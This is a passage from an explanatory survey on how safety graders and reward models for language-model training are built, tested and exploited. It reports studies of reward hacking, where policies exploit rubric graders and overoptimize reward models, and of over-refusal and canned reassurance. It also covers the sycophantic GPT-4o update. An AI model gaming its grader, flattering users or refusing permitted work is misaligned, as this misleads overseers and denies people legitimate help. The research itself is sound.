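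All of this relies on automatic graders, and the main safety grader applies OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI therefore also asked people to compare the two matched models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers per comparison who used their own judgement and didn't see the policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained response more helpful in 30%, and called the rest ties. They also preferred the safe-completion model's balance between helping and avoiding harm.

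The average safety rating rose only slightly, from 2.51 to 2.57 on the reviewers' scale from 0 to 3, although the share of responses in the lowest category fell by a third. The main argument for safe-completions is therefore that people found the model much more helpful and no less safe. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists the method as a feature of every GPT-5 model.

### Changing the rules, and writing them well

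Written rules are easy to change. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that check whether a text breaks a policy supplied with it. They are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, this tool lets OpenAI update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. However, this approach requires more computation and gives slower answers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends such models for nuanced subjects and for risks with few labelled examples, where speed matters less than a good explanation.

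Rules can also be much more specific than a constitution. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes principles that apply to every prompt from *rubrics*, lists of criteria that can be written for a single prompt. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to train models that reason before answering. For each harmful prompt, one language model writes guidance on what sound safety reasoning should cover, what harmful content might appear, and what safe advice would be useful. GPT-4o then scores each response on four criteria: whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether the whole response is free of malicious content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful.

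Removing the score for malicious content did the most damage. In a 7-billion-parameter model, safety on one set of jailbreak prompts fell from 98.4% to 66.4%. Detailed rules about harmful requests did not teach the model which requests were harmless, so it over-refused. The starting model refused about 5% of harmless prompts across three tests, and the trained one refused 48%. Sun and colleagues had to add harmless prompts and guidance specific to those prompts, which cut refusals to 22% but also lowered average safety from 99.0% to 96.1%.

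Good grading also depends on well-written rules. In *RubricBench* (2026), people and language models judged pairs of responses using either human-written or model-written rubrics. Even people struggled with the poor model-written ones, so the study concludes that the quality of the rubric matters more than the grader's reasoning. In one example, a model-written rubric rewarded following the user's instructions to the letter, so even a better grader who applied it faithfully would accept content that broke the safety policy.

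Shan and Shao note that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while free-text criticism is expressive but hard to turn into a number. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), experts reviewed each prompt's rubric before use to check that it covered every harmful behaviour the prompt asked for, clearly separated harmful from permitted content, and had no missing or contradictory criteria.

### How much should each rule count?

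RBR fits its weights to a known ranking, and Sun and colleagues simply count their four scores equally. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, propose weighting rules by how scattered their ratings are. They had a language model rate the responses in about 70,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule, they measured how often the response that people preferred got the higher rating. They also calculated the *entropy* of the rule's ratings,

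H = −Σ p(z) · log p(z),

where p(z) is the share of responses with rating z. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

Rules with more scattered ratings predicted human preferences less well. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on the HH-RLHF data and −0.96 on the PKU-SafeRLHF data. ENCORE therefore gives rule k the weight

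w_k = e^(−H_k/τ) / Σ_j e^(−H_j/τ),

with τ normally set to 2. If one rule's entropy is 2 higher than another's, it gets about 37% of the other's weight.

On RewardBench's safety tasks, this raised accuracy from 85.5% with equal weights to 88.5%. Most of the gain came from one group of questions that a model should decline, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Almost all the rest came from the harmless XSTest questions, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.4%.

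The correlation is striking but comes from only ten rules on two datasets, and scattered ratings don't always mean a bad rule. A rule that gives 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one would be perfect, but it would have the highest possible entropy for a two-point scale, so ENCORE would give it a low weight. A rule that gives every response a 1 is useless, but it has zero entropy and would get the largest weight. Li and colleagues prove that training gives little weight to a "maximally entropic" rule, but they define this as a rule that doesn't rate better responses higher. That definition describes an uninformative rule, while the entropy formula measures how spread out the ratings are. The method seems best as a starting point that takes little computation when there is no ranking to fit.

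### Do graders and people reach the same verdict?

Even with a written policy, people don't always agree. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators labelled responses against a safety policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium. All three agreed on an average of 87.7% of responses across nine sets, but on only 64% in the hardest set. The three experts in *Beyond Binary Labels*, who had worked on safety evaluation before, all agreed 97.88% of the time.

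Language models often fall short of that. *IndicSafe* (2026) had bilingual annotators and GPT-4o label the same 3,000 responses, mostly in South Asian languages, under closely matched guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, 0.64 would mean agreeing 82% of the time. Many disagreements involved borderline cases.

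In *BabelSafe* (2026), annotators saw the relevant safety rule and decided whether each text broke it. Their verdicts matched a language model's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time for responses deliberately written to fall close to the line. Safe-completion training deals with such borderline responses because it aims to give as much help as the safety rules permit. A reward that pushes a model towards the line therefore relies on the grader where it is least reliable.

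Graders also find it harder to agree on finer scores. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), people and a language model applied the same policy, and they agreed more consistently on whether a response was safe than on its severity from 1 to 5. This is a difficulty for rewards that depend on degrees of safety. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) also reports high rates of disagreement among five language models that labelled the same safety data.

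Accuracy drops further when a grader has to apply several policies at once. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* counts a verdict as correct only if it matches the expert labels under every policy supplied. By this measure, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of texts and GPT-5 Thinking on 43.2%, according to the report's figures as quoted in *GPT-OSS-Safeguard*, a guide by the vendor CometAPI. The test is harsh, since a grader that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent mistakes, would get all ten right only about 48% of the time. Still, a developer who puts a whole rulebook into one prompt can expect the grader to misapply at least one rule quite often, which supports RBR's approach of asking narrow questions separately.

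The companies that train the leading models publish much less about their own graders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as its main safety measure. This is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions don't break the company's policies. The test prompts are deliberately difficult and are run without the additional safeguards that protect the released product. A separate chart plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. The card notes that scores from older cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and datasets change over time. Its section on safe completions doesn't report how often the graders agree with people.

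System cards occasionally reveal a grader's mistake. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI traced a low safety score to requests to translate text with disallowed content. The company's policies allow such translations, so the model should not have lost points for them.

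## Testing a grader before training with it

OpenAI noticed its grader's mistake about translations only after the mistake had lowered a model's score. Developers would rather find such mistakes before they train a policy with the grader. At that stage the grader is fixed, so they can give it any prompt and response, see the score, and expect it to behave the same way in the next test. The most common check is a benchmark, a public set of prompts with responses that somebody has already judged.

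### Refusals and answers in the benchmarks

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The grader gets an item right if it scores the better response higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The safety part has 740 items. In 490 of them the better response is a refusal. The other 250 use XSTest's harmless prompts, like the one about killing a Python process, and there the better response answers the question. A grader that always preferred the refusal would therefore get 66% of the safety items right without ever telling a dangerous request from a harmless one. The separate results for the two kinds of XSTest prompt are more useful than the overall safety score:

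| Model used as grader | Correct when refusal is right | Correct when an answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 66.2% | 94.8% |

Starling does well both on prompts that should be refused and on prompts that should be answered. Qwen tends to favor refusals, so a policy trained with it would probably refuse too often. UltraRM tends to favor answering every prompt, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

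In RewardBench, the two responses often come from different models, so a grader can sometimes pass by recognising which model writes better. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to write both responses in most of its test. For 157 harmless XSTest prompts, GPT-4o wrote a normal answer and then, under instructions to be over-cautious, a refusal. For 284 harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusal but an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer, so a grader could still exploit differences between the models in that part. A grader that always preferred the refusal would score 64% on safety.

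Both benchmarks treat safety as a choice between refusing and complying. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether a grader can pick the better of two harmless responses, which matters to a developer who wants refusals to include an explanation. The researchers collected responses from 14 models to 1,021 red-teaming prompts and had GPT-4 rate each response on a five-point scale. Some test items are pairs of responses. In others, the grader passes only if it ranks one good response above every worse one in a list.

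GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, ranked first overall. It got 81.4% of the harmlessness pairs right but only 68.2% of the harmlessness lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge of helpfulness but got only 51.8% of the harmlessness lists right. One reason for the low harmlessness scores is that some chat models, following their safety training, give a neutral verdict when asked to compare harmful text.

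The labels limit what these scores can show. When three people judged a sample of RMB's harmlessness pairs, they agreed with GPT-4's labels 78.0% of the time, compared with 89.1% for RewardBench's simpler pairs. GPT-4o's score of 81.4% is already above the 78.0% human agreement rate. A higher score might only show that a grader makes similar judgments to GPT-4.

Zhou and colleagues also report that among the top ten graders, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57, which they take as evidence of a trade-off. This is probably misleading, because graders reach the top ten by having a high combined score. One that is mediocre at judging helpfulness has to be excellent at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. That selection pushes the correlation down even if no trade-off exists. Across all 19 graders in their published results, those with higher average helpfulness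 scores also tended to have higher average harmlessness scores, with a rank correlation of about +0.67.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the newest of the four benchmarks and the least balanced on refusals. It mostly uses prompts from real users that had not appeared in other tests. The grader must choose the one right response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%, and leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. But each of the 450 safety items has one response that declines and three that comply, so a grader that only detects refusals, like Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only scorer, could get every item right.

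The best reward model in the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% and scored 96.7% on safety. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models used as judges, scored 89.5% and 88.1% on safety. Their lower scores may reflect disagreement with the benchmark's answers rather than worse judgment. In one sample item, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the benchmark counts refusal as correct because of the risk of infection. A judge that preferred a careful answer would lose the point, though many people would agree with its choice. Malik and colleagues left out several categories where opinions differ, but they couldn't remove every such case.

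Another part of RewardBench 2 tests how a grader scores questions with several correct answers. Both "red" and "green" are correct responses to "Name a color of the rainbow", so a grader should score them about equally and well above any wrong answer. The test compares the score gap between right and wrong answers with the gap among the right ones. A grader that strongly prefers "red" would pass an ordinary accuracy test, but a policy trained on its scores would learn to say "red" every time.

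*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) evaluates language-model judges on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, though it drops the rainbow-style questions because they don't fit its format. A developer who relies on RewardBench 2 for safety should add harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### Does a high score lead to a good policy?

Malik and colleagues tested this in two ways. The first was *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes several responses and the grader picks one, with no further training. They had the model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt and let 113 reward models choose among them. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of their choices.

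They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Four of those runs show how differently this turned out:

| Reward model built on | RewardBench 2 score | Average task score, best of 16 | Average task score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, good training | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
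| Tulu 3 8B SFT, poor training settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, very low accuracy | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The policy scored 54.1 before training. The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved it, while one that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark improved it by six points. (The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they are comparable only down each column.)

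Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. The Llama-based reward models and the Tulu policy descend from the same base model, but the differences in their later training were enough to cause the failure. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those used for PPO also hurt, though less. Among reward models that matched the policy, those scoring from about 50 to 69 on the benchmark did about equally well.

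A benchmark can rule out a terrible grader, but it's a poor way to choose between two decent ones for reinforcement learning. The strong best-of-16 result can't be assumed to hold for safety, because its seven tasks cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, and none measures harmful answers or over-refusal.

The other attempts to validate benchmarks are weaker. Liu and colleagues included safety tests and found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the quality of PPO-trained policies, against 0.21 for RewardBench. But they had only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues also included a safety test, but checked only best-of-N sampling. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the top models' RewardBench scores and their results in training. Benchmarks are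 probably best used to narrow down the candidates before a short training run with each one that remains.

### Partial compliance gets low scores

A grader can pass all these tests and still give low scores to the responses that users want. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) checked for this with partial compliance, which participants in its user study liked best of four ways of declining a request.

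The researchers wrote 45 neutral questions and gave each a benign and a malicious motive. For example, someone asking how to recover deleted messages from a phone might want to rescue a relative's family photos or expose another person's private conversations. GPT-4o wrote five responses to each question: a direct refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. Five reward models scored each response with the benign motive, with the malicious motive and with no motive, and GPT-4o also rated the responses. The researchers repeated the test on 440 requests from CASE-Bench, which sound harmful but can be harmless in context.

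The graders often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four ways of declining, whatever the motive. When the motive was malicious, several graders ranked direct refusal first, although users rated it much lower. On the neutral questions, the graders typically preferred full or partial compliance, but switched to refusals when a malicious motive was added.

The reward models gave conflicting rankings on CASE-Bench. Two of them, QRM-Gemma and a Tulu model, ranked full compliance first even when the request had a malicious motive, while others ranked it lower. Two developers who chose different graders from the same public leaderboard could therefore train policies with opposite faults.

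Partial compliance, by definition, gave no actionable details, so a direct refusal was little safer and was less useful to everyone. That is a better argument that the low score for partial compliance is a mistake than user preference alone. Participants liked full compliance even more, including when their assigned motive was malicious, and a safety grader should disagree with them in those cases.

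However, Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a response that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". A grader might reasonably give such a response a low score but still reward one that gives useful general information and openly states what it leaves out. The safe completions that OpenAI trains for are closer to the second kind. A developer would need to score both kinds to find out whether the grader penalizes partial help or only vagueness.

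### Layout, length and flattery

People can also disagree with a grader because it responds to style. Liu and colleagues give a small example in which the reward model URM scored three statements about Schrödinger's cat, the physics thought experiment. The correct statement, that it illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the statement wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong statement raised its score to 4.66.

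To measure this, the benchmark includes three versions of every response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the better response with each version of the worse one gives nine comparisons. The hard ones are the three where the worse response has the more elaborate style.

The top reward model in their results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right 89.0% of the time on easy comparisons, where the better response had the more elaborate style, and 74.7% when the styles matched. On hard comparisons, where the better response was plainer, it was right 46.6% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Not every model has this bias. SOLAR-10.7B did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, which suggests that it favours plain responses.

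Style mattered much less when the question was whether to refuse. The same Skywork model averaged 95.7% on safety over all nine comparisons, so it must have got at least 87% of the three hard ones right, even if it made no mistakes on the other six. A refusal and a harmful answer differ so much that formatting rarely hides the difference. Style is more likely to mislead a grader when it compares two safe responses, and those comparisons determine whether a policy learns to help.

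Flattery and vagueness can raise scores too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) edited responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Graders preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and their choices conflicted with human preferences in about 40% of cases. In existing comparison data, these features had a slightly negative average correlation with human choices (−0.12) but a positive one with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36), suggesting that the model relied on them much more than people do.

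Graders also tend to favor text from related models. Malik and colleagues compared how different reward models ranked responses from eight language models, and found that each tended to rank its own base model's output somewhat higher than other reward models did.

A layout test is easy to run badly, though. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model rearrange thousands of answers while keeping their meaning. The language model added Markdown structure to medical and coding answers and removed it from answers about Singapore's culture. Five reward models then scored the originals and the rewrites. The table gives the share of answers whose score went up.

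| Reward model | Medical, structure added | Coding, structure added | Singapore, structure removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkGemma | 40% | 19% | 30% |
| SkyworkLlama | 37% | 39% | 19% |
| URM | 14% | 8% | 28% |
| QRM | 22% | 12% | 24% |
| InternLM2 | 92% | 97% | 2% |

InternLM2 clearly rewards structure, since its scores rose when the rewrite added it and fell when the rewrite removed it. The other four models usually gave rewritten answers lower scores whether the rewrite added or removed structure, which a simple bias for or against Markdown can't explain. The rewriting model had only 8 billion parameters and may have damaged some answers, especially code. The rewritten Singapore answers were also shorter, so that comparison changed both length and layout.

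Li and colleagues conclude that the reward models are unreliable, partly because most of them gave the restructured answers lower scores, even though training chatbots on those answers usually made the chatbots safer. That seems too harsh, because a reward model has no information about how training on ten thousand such answers would affect another model's safety. The same study also found that chatbots trained on the 4,000 medical answers that a reward model scored highest were always safer than those trained on the 4,000 it scored lowest. The stronger evidence against the reward models is that they scored identical edits very differently.

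### Tracing a grader's habits to its data

Edits can show that a grader likes a feature, but not where it learned to. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, looked for the answer in the training comparisons. They used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They separated *target features*, the qualities that developers want the reward model to learn, from *spoiler features*, which it should ignore. A regression then estimates how much each feature contributes to the score:

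score = a + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + error,

where each f measures how strongly a feature is present. The coefficient b is that feature's *imprint*. If flattery had an imprint of 0.5, a response with one more unit of flattery would score half a point higher on average, with the other measured features held equal.

The reward models showed clear imprints of the target features but were also sensitive to the spoilers. The researchers also measured *alignment resistance*, the share of comparisons in which a reward model still prefers the response that people rejected. It reached 26% among comparisons where language-model labellers disagreed with the human choices. Many failures involved ambiguous examples.

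"Resistance" is a slightly misleading word for a reward model's disagreement with a label, because the model may sometimes be right. Chehbouni and colleagues found that many preferred responses in this dataset are broken or harmful. The 26% is most useful as a list of examples for people to reread. Imprints also need careful interpretation, because they measure association. If longer responses in the data contain more correct information and the regression has no measure of correctness, it will attribute the effect of correctness to length. Editing one response at a time avoids that problem.

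### A worked audit

This example uses the earlier question about how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. The baseline response explains in two plain sentences that thieves can relay the key's radio signal to the car, and that keeping the key in a signal-blocking pouch helps prevent this. Each of the other four responses changes one property of the baseline. The safety and helpfulness scores are invented, and higher is better for both.

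| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Same words as a bulleted list | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Baseline plus a repetition of its second sentence | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Baseline after a compliment on the question | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Baseline with "take sensible precautions" in place of the pouch | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Only the differences from the baseline matter here. The list scores 0.8 points higher for helpfulness, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 69% of people would find it more helpful. The developer can test this by showing people both versions and asking which is more helpful. If about 69% choose the list, the grader is right about layout, but if they split evenly, the grader is biased toward lists.

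The half-point gain from the repetition is harder to defend, because the repetition gives the reader nothing new. The compliment raises the safety score by 0.4 although the information is identical, so the safety scorer has probably learned to associate politeness with harmlessness.

The vague version is the most worrying. It omits the baseline's only practical advice, yet its helpfulness score falls by just 0.1, and its safety score rises by 0.9 even though the pouch was never dangerous. If the developer adds the two scores, the vague response's total is 0.8 points higher than the baseline's. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the vague response over the baseline by e⁸, or about 3,000.

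A result from one prompt could easily be a fluke, so the developer should make the same edits to several hundred responses and average the differences in score. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, 400 prompts are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.1 points. It also helps to run each edit in reverse, for instance by turning lists back into plain sentences. If lists really raise the score, removing them should lower it.

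When a language model does the editing, the audit needs a control that the same model has reworded without changing any of the properties under test. Suppose the control scores 0.3 points below the original, and the model's list version scores 0.8 points above it. The rewriting itself seems to lower the score by 0.3 points, so the effect of the list format is closer to 1.1 points.

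## What happens when a model is trained against the grader

Every test so far used responses that somebody had chosen or edited. In training, the policy writes the responses, and after enough updates the grader is scoring text unlike anything in the comparisons it was trained on.

Even random errors cause trouble, because training favours the responses that the grader overrates. If the policy writes 16 equally good responses to a prompt and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the grader will overrate the highest-scoring one by about 1.8 points on average.

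Random errors like these slow progress without reversing it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out the case where a score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of a response is then

score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, so quality keeps rising but falls further behind the score.

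Quality goes down only if the reward model's errors change as training changes the policy. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to favour length without limit. It then keeps raising the score for extra text that helps nobody, and no comparison in its data could have corrected this. In related experiments, the team saw policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

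### The score rises while quality falls

Measuring this directly would require people to judge responses throughout training, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then trained policies against the imitations and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' responses.

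The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the training score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d · (a − b · log d),

where a sets the early gain and b sets how fast the grader's errors eat into it. This curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and at about 2.7 times that distance the whole improvement is gone. Larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so their peak came later and higher. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

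The KL penalty was a weak defence. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the size of the penalty, so raising the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had used a penalty coefficient (β) of just 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

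The gold model only imitates people, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Real over-optimisation could therefore be worse than these curves show.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. Correcting those methods for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticizes earlier research for usually taking the reward model as given and not studying how far a policy can move on a given set of preference data, which a developer with a fixed labelling budget needs to know.

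### Too much safety

Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimisation by splitting their comparisons in half and training a scorer on each half. They used one scorer to train the policy and the other only to evaluate it. Their scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples, after which the scorer used in training rated the policy higher than the other did. Larger scorers were more robust to over-optimisation.

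This check needs no new judgements, but both scorers are trained on the same kind of data and can make the same mistake. Both would probably have given high scores to the over-cautious policy the team trained early in the project, which gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues found the cause by comparing the policy's scores with those in the scorer's own training data. On red-teaming prompts, the policy scored higher for harmlessness than nearly all the responses in the harmlessness data, while its helpfulness score was still within the ordinary range. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and expected such a policy to be very hard to red-team but not very helpful. Declining is also easier to learn than helping, because it only requires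 recognising a harmful request.

The researchers first tried training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, where a canned reply scores badly. This partly solved the problem, but it couldn't teach the policy what a good refusal looks like because the data contained so few examples.

Their second fix was to collect fresh comparisons roughly every week. Workers compared responses from the newest policies, and the team added the results to the old data and trained new scorers and policies. This gave the scorers examples of the high-scoring responses they had judged least reliably. Training also makes a policy's responses more alike, so the team showed workers responses from several versions of the policy at once to keep some variety.

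The final scorer matched people's choices on 74% of comparisons from the earliest models, 70% of those where an early scorer had already picked out the best responses, and 67% of those from the repeatedly retrained policies. Two things may partly explain the drop: better responses are harder to tell apart, and the scorer had fewer very good responses to learn from. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a perfect scorer matches a person's choice only 74% of the time when two responses are 1.05 points apart, and 67% when they are 0.71 points apart.

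To test the value of fresh data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons came entirely from the earliest models, and the second's were split evenly among all three generations of models. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. The experiment covered only helpfulness, so it doesn't show that fresh comparisons fix over-caution.

Gao and colleagues estimate what repeated retraining should bring. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula gives a total of

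k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k).

The gain over a single round is b · d · log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, and every round needs new labels. This estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, which is optimistic if responses keep getting harder to tell apart. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

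### Stock phrases and blanket refusals

Replacing the workers' harm labels with written principles removed the canned refusals but led to a different shortcut. When Bai and colleagues trained their Constitutional AI policy for too long, it became overly harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-teaming prompts. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the policy firmly said no, then assured the user of their worth and offered to listen if they wanted to talk. Reassurance like this fits almost any prompt, so if it raises the safety score slightly, it does so on almost all of them.

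The team rewrote some principles to discourage over-reactive and accusatory replies. This seemed to help, but they judged the result by reading samples rather than by measuring it.

In the same project, an automatic harmfulness score for the policy trained on human labels kept improving as training continued, but crowdworkers rated the policy's harmlessness lower late in training. The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones, and the team suspects that the policy was becoming more and more evasive.

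A policy can also learn to trigger refusals regardless of the request. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a safety message that is added before the user's prompt, and a separate chat model then answers. They warn that if the reward covers only harmful requests, the small model may learn to write the same refusal message for every prompt.

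The remedy was to mix in harmless school maths questions. A wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores 0.8 plus up to 0.2 for brevity, so a message that makes the chat model refuse loses the reward. This should penalise blanket refusal, but maths questions don't resemble dangerous requests, so a model could learn to let the maths questions through and still block the question about killing a Python process.

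### Too much approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company regards this as a safety concern as well as an annoyance.

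OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. It also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company hasn't published the signals' weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the user ratings contributed to the problem.

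Before launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on this change because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, and a policy that had learned to win approval in the moment would do well on both. In its first explanation, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

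OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing its release. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow behaviour problems to block a launch even when a model's metrics are good. This policy would sometimes mean delaying a popular model because a few testers have doubts they can't quantify.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled version of this experiment at Meta, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart, which users did for about 0.1% of messages. They added the model's score to separate helpfulness and safety scores, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and tested the resulting policies on real users.

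| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Fell slightly | Fell |
| 0.3 | +28% | Fell further | Fell by a similar amount |

The paper's summary says that helpfulness and safety held steady, but its detailed results show both scores falling. The chatbot's tone also became more positive and bubbly. When the team optimised too hard for heart reactions from users, the chatbot repeatedly ended its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model probably came to favour farewells because users often left a heart when ending a conversation warmly.

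The heart score also penalised some valid refusals, because people rarely react warmly when a chatbot declines. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety score to offset this penalty as well as to discourage harm.

Before this training, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in heart reactions across ten versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained directly for hearts. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the reward model could judge an ordinary update, but weaker evidence that it would stay accurate once a policy was trained against it.

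### Exploiting a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn to exploit a rubric, even though a rubric spells out what earns a reward. They used medical and science questions. During training, one language model graded each response against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the responses of the model being trained.

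At each interval, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and measured how many of them all three stronger models rejected.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker grader, most of the criteria it newly marked as met were not met according to any stronger judge. Often a criterion had two parts and the response met only one. For example, a rubric might ask for a drug's name and its maximum dose, and the grader would give credit for the name alone. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

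However, a better grader can't correct for what a rubric leaves out. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with the stronger grader to its starting model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

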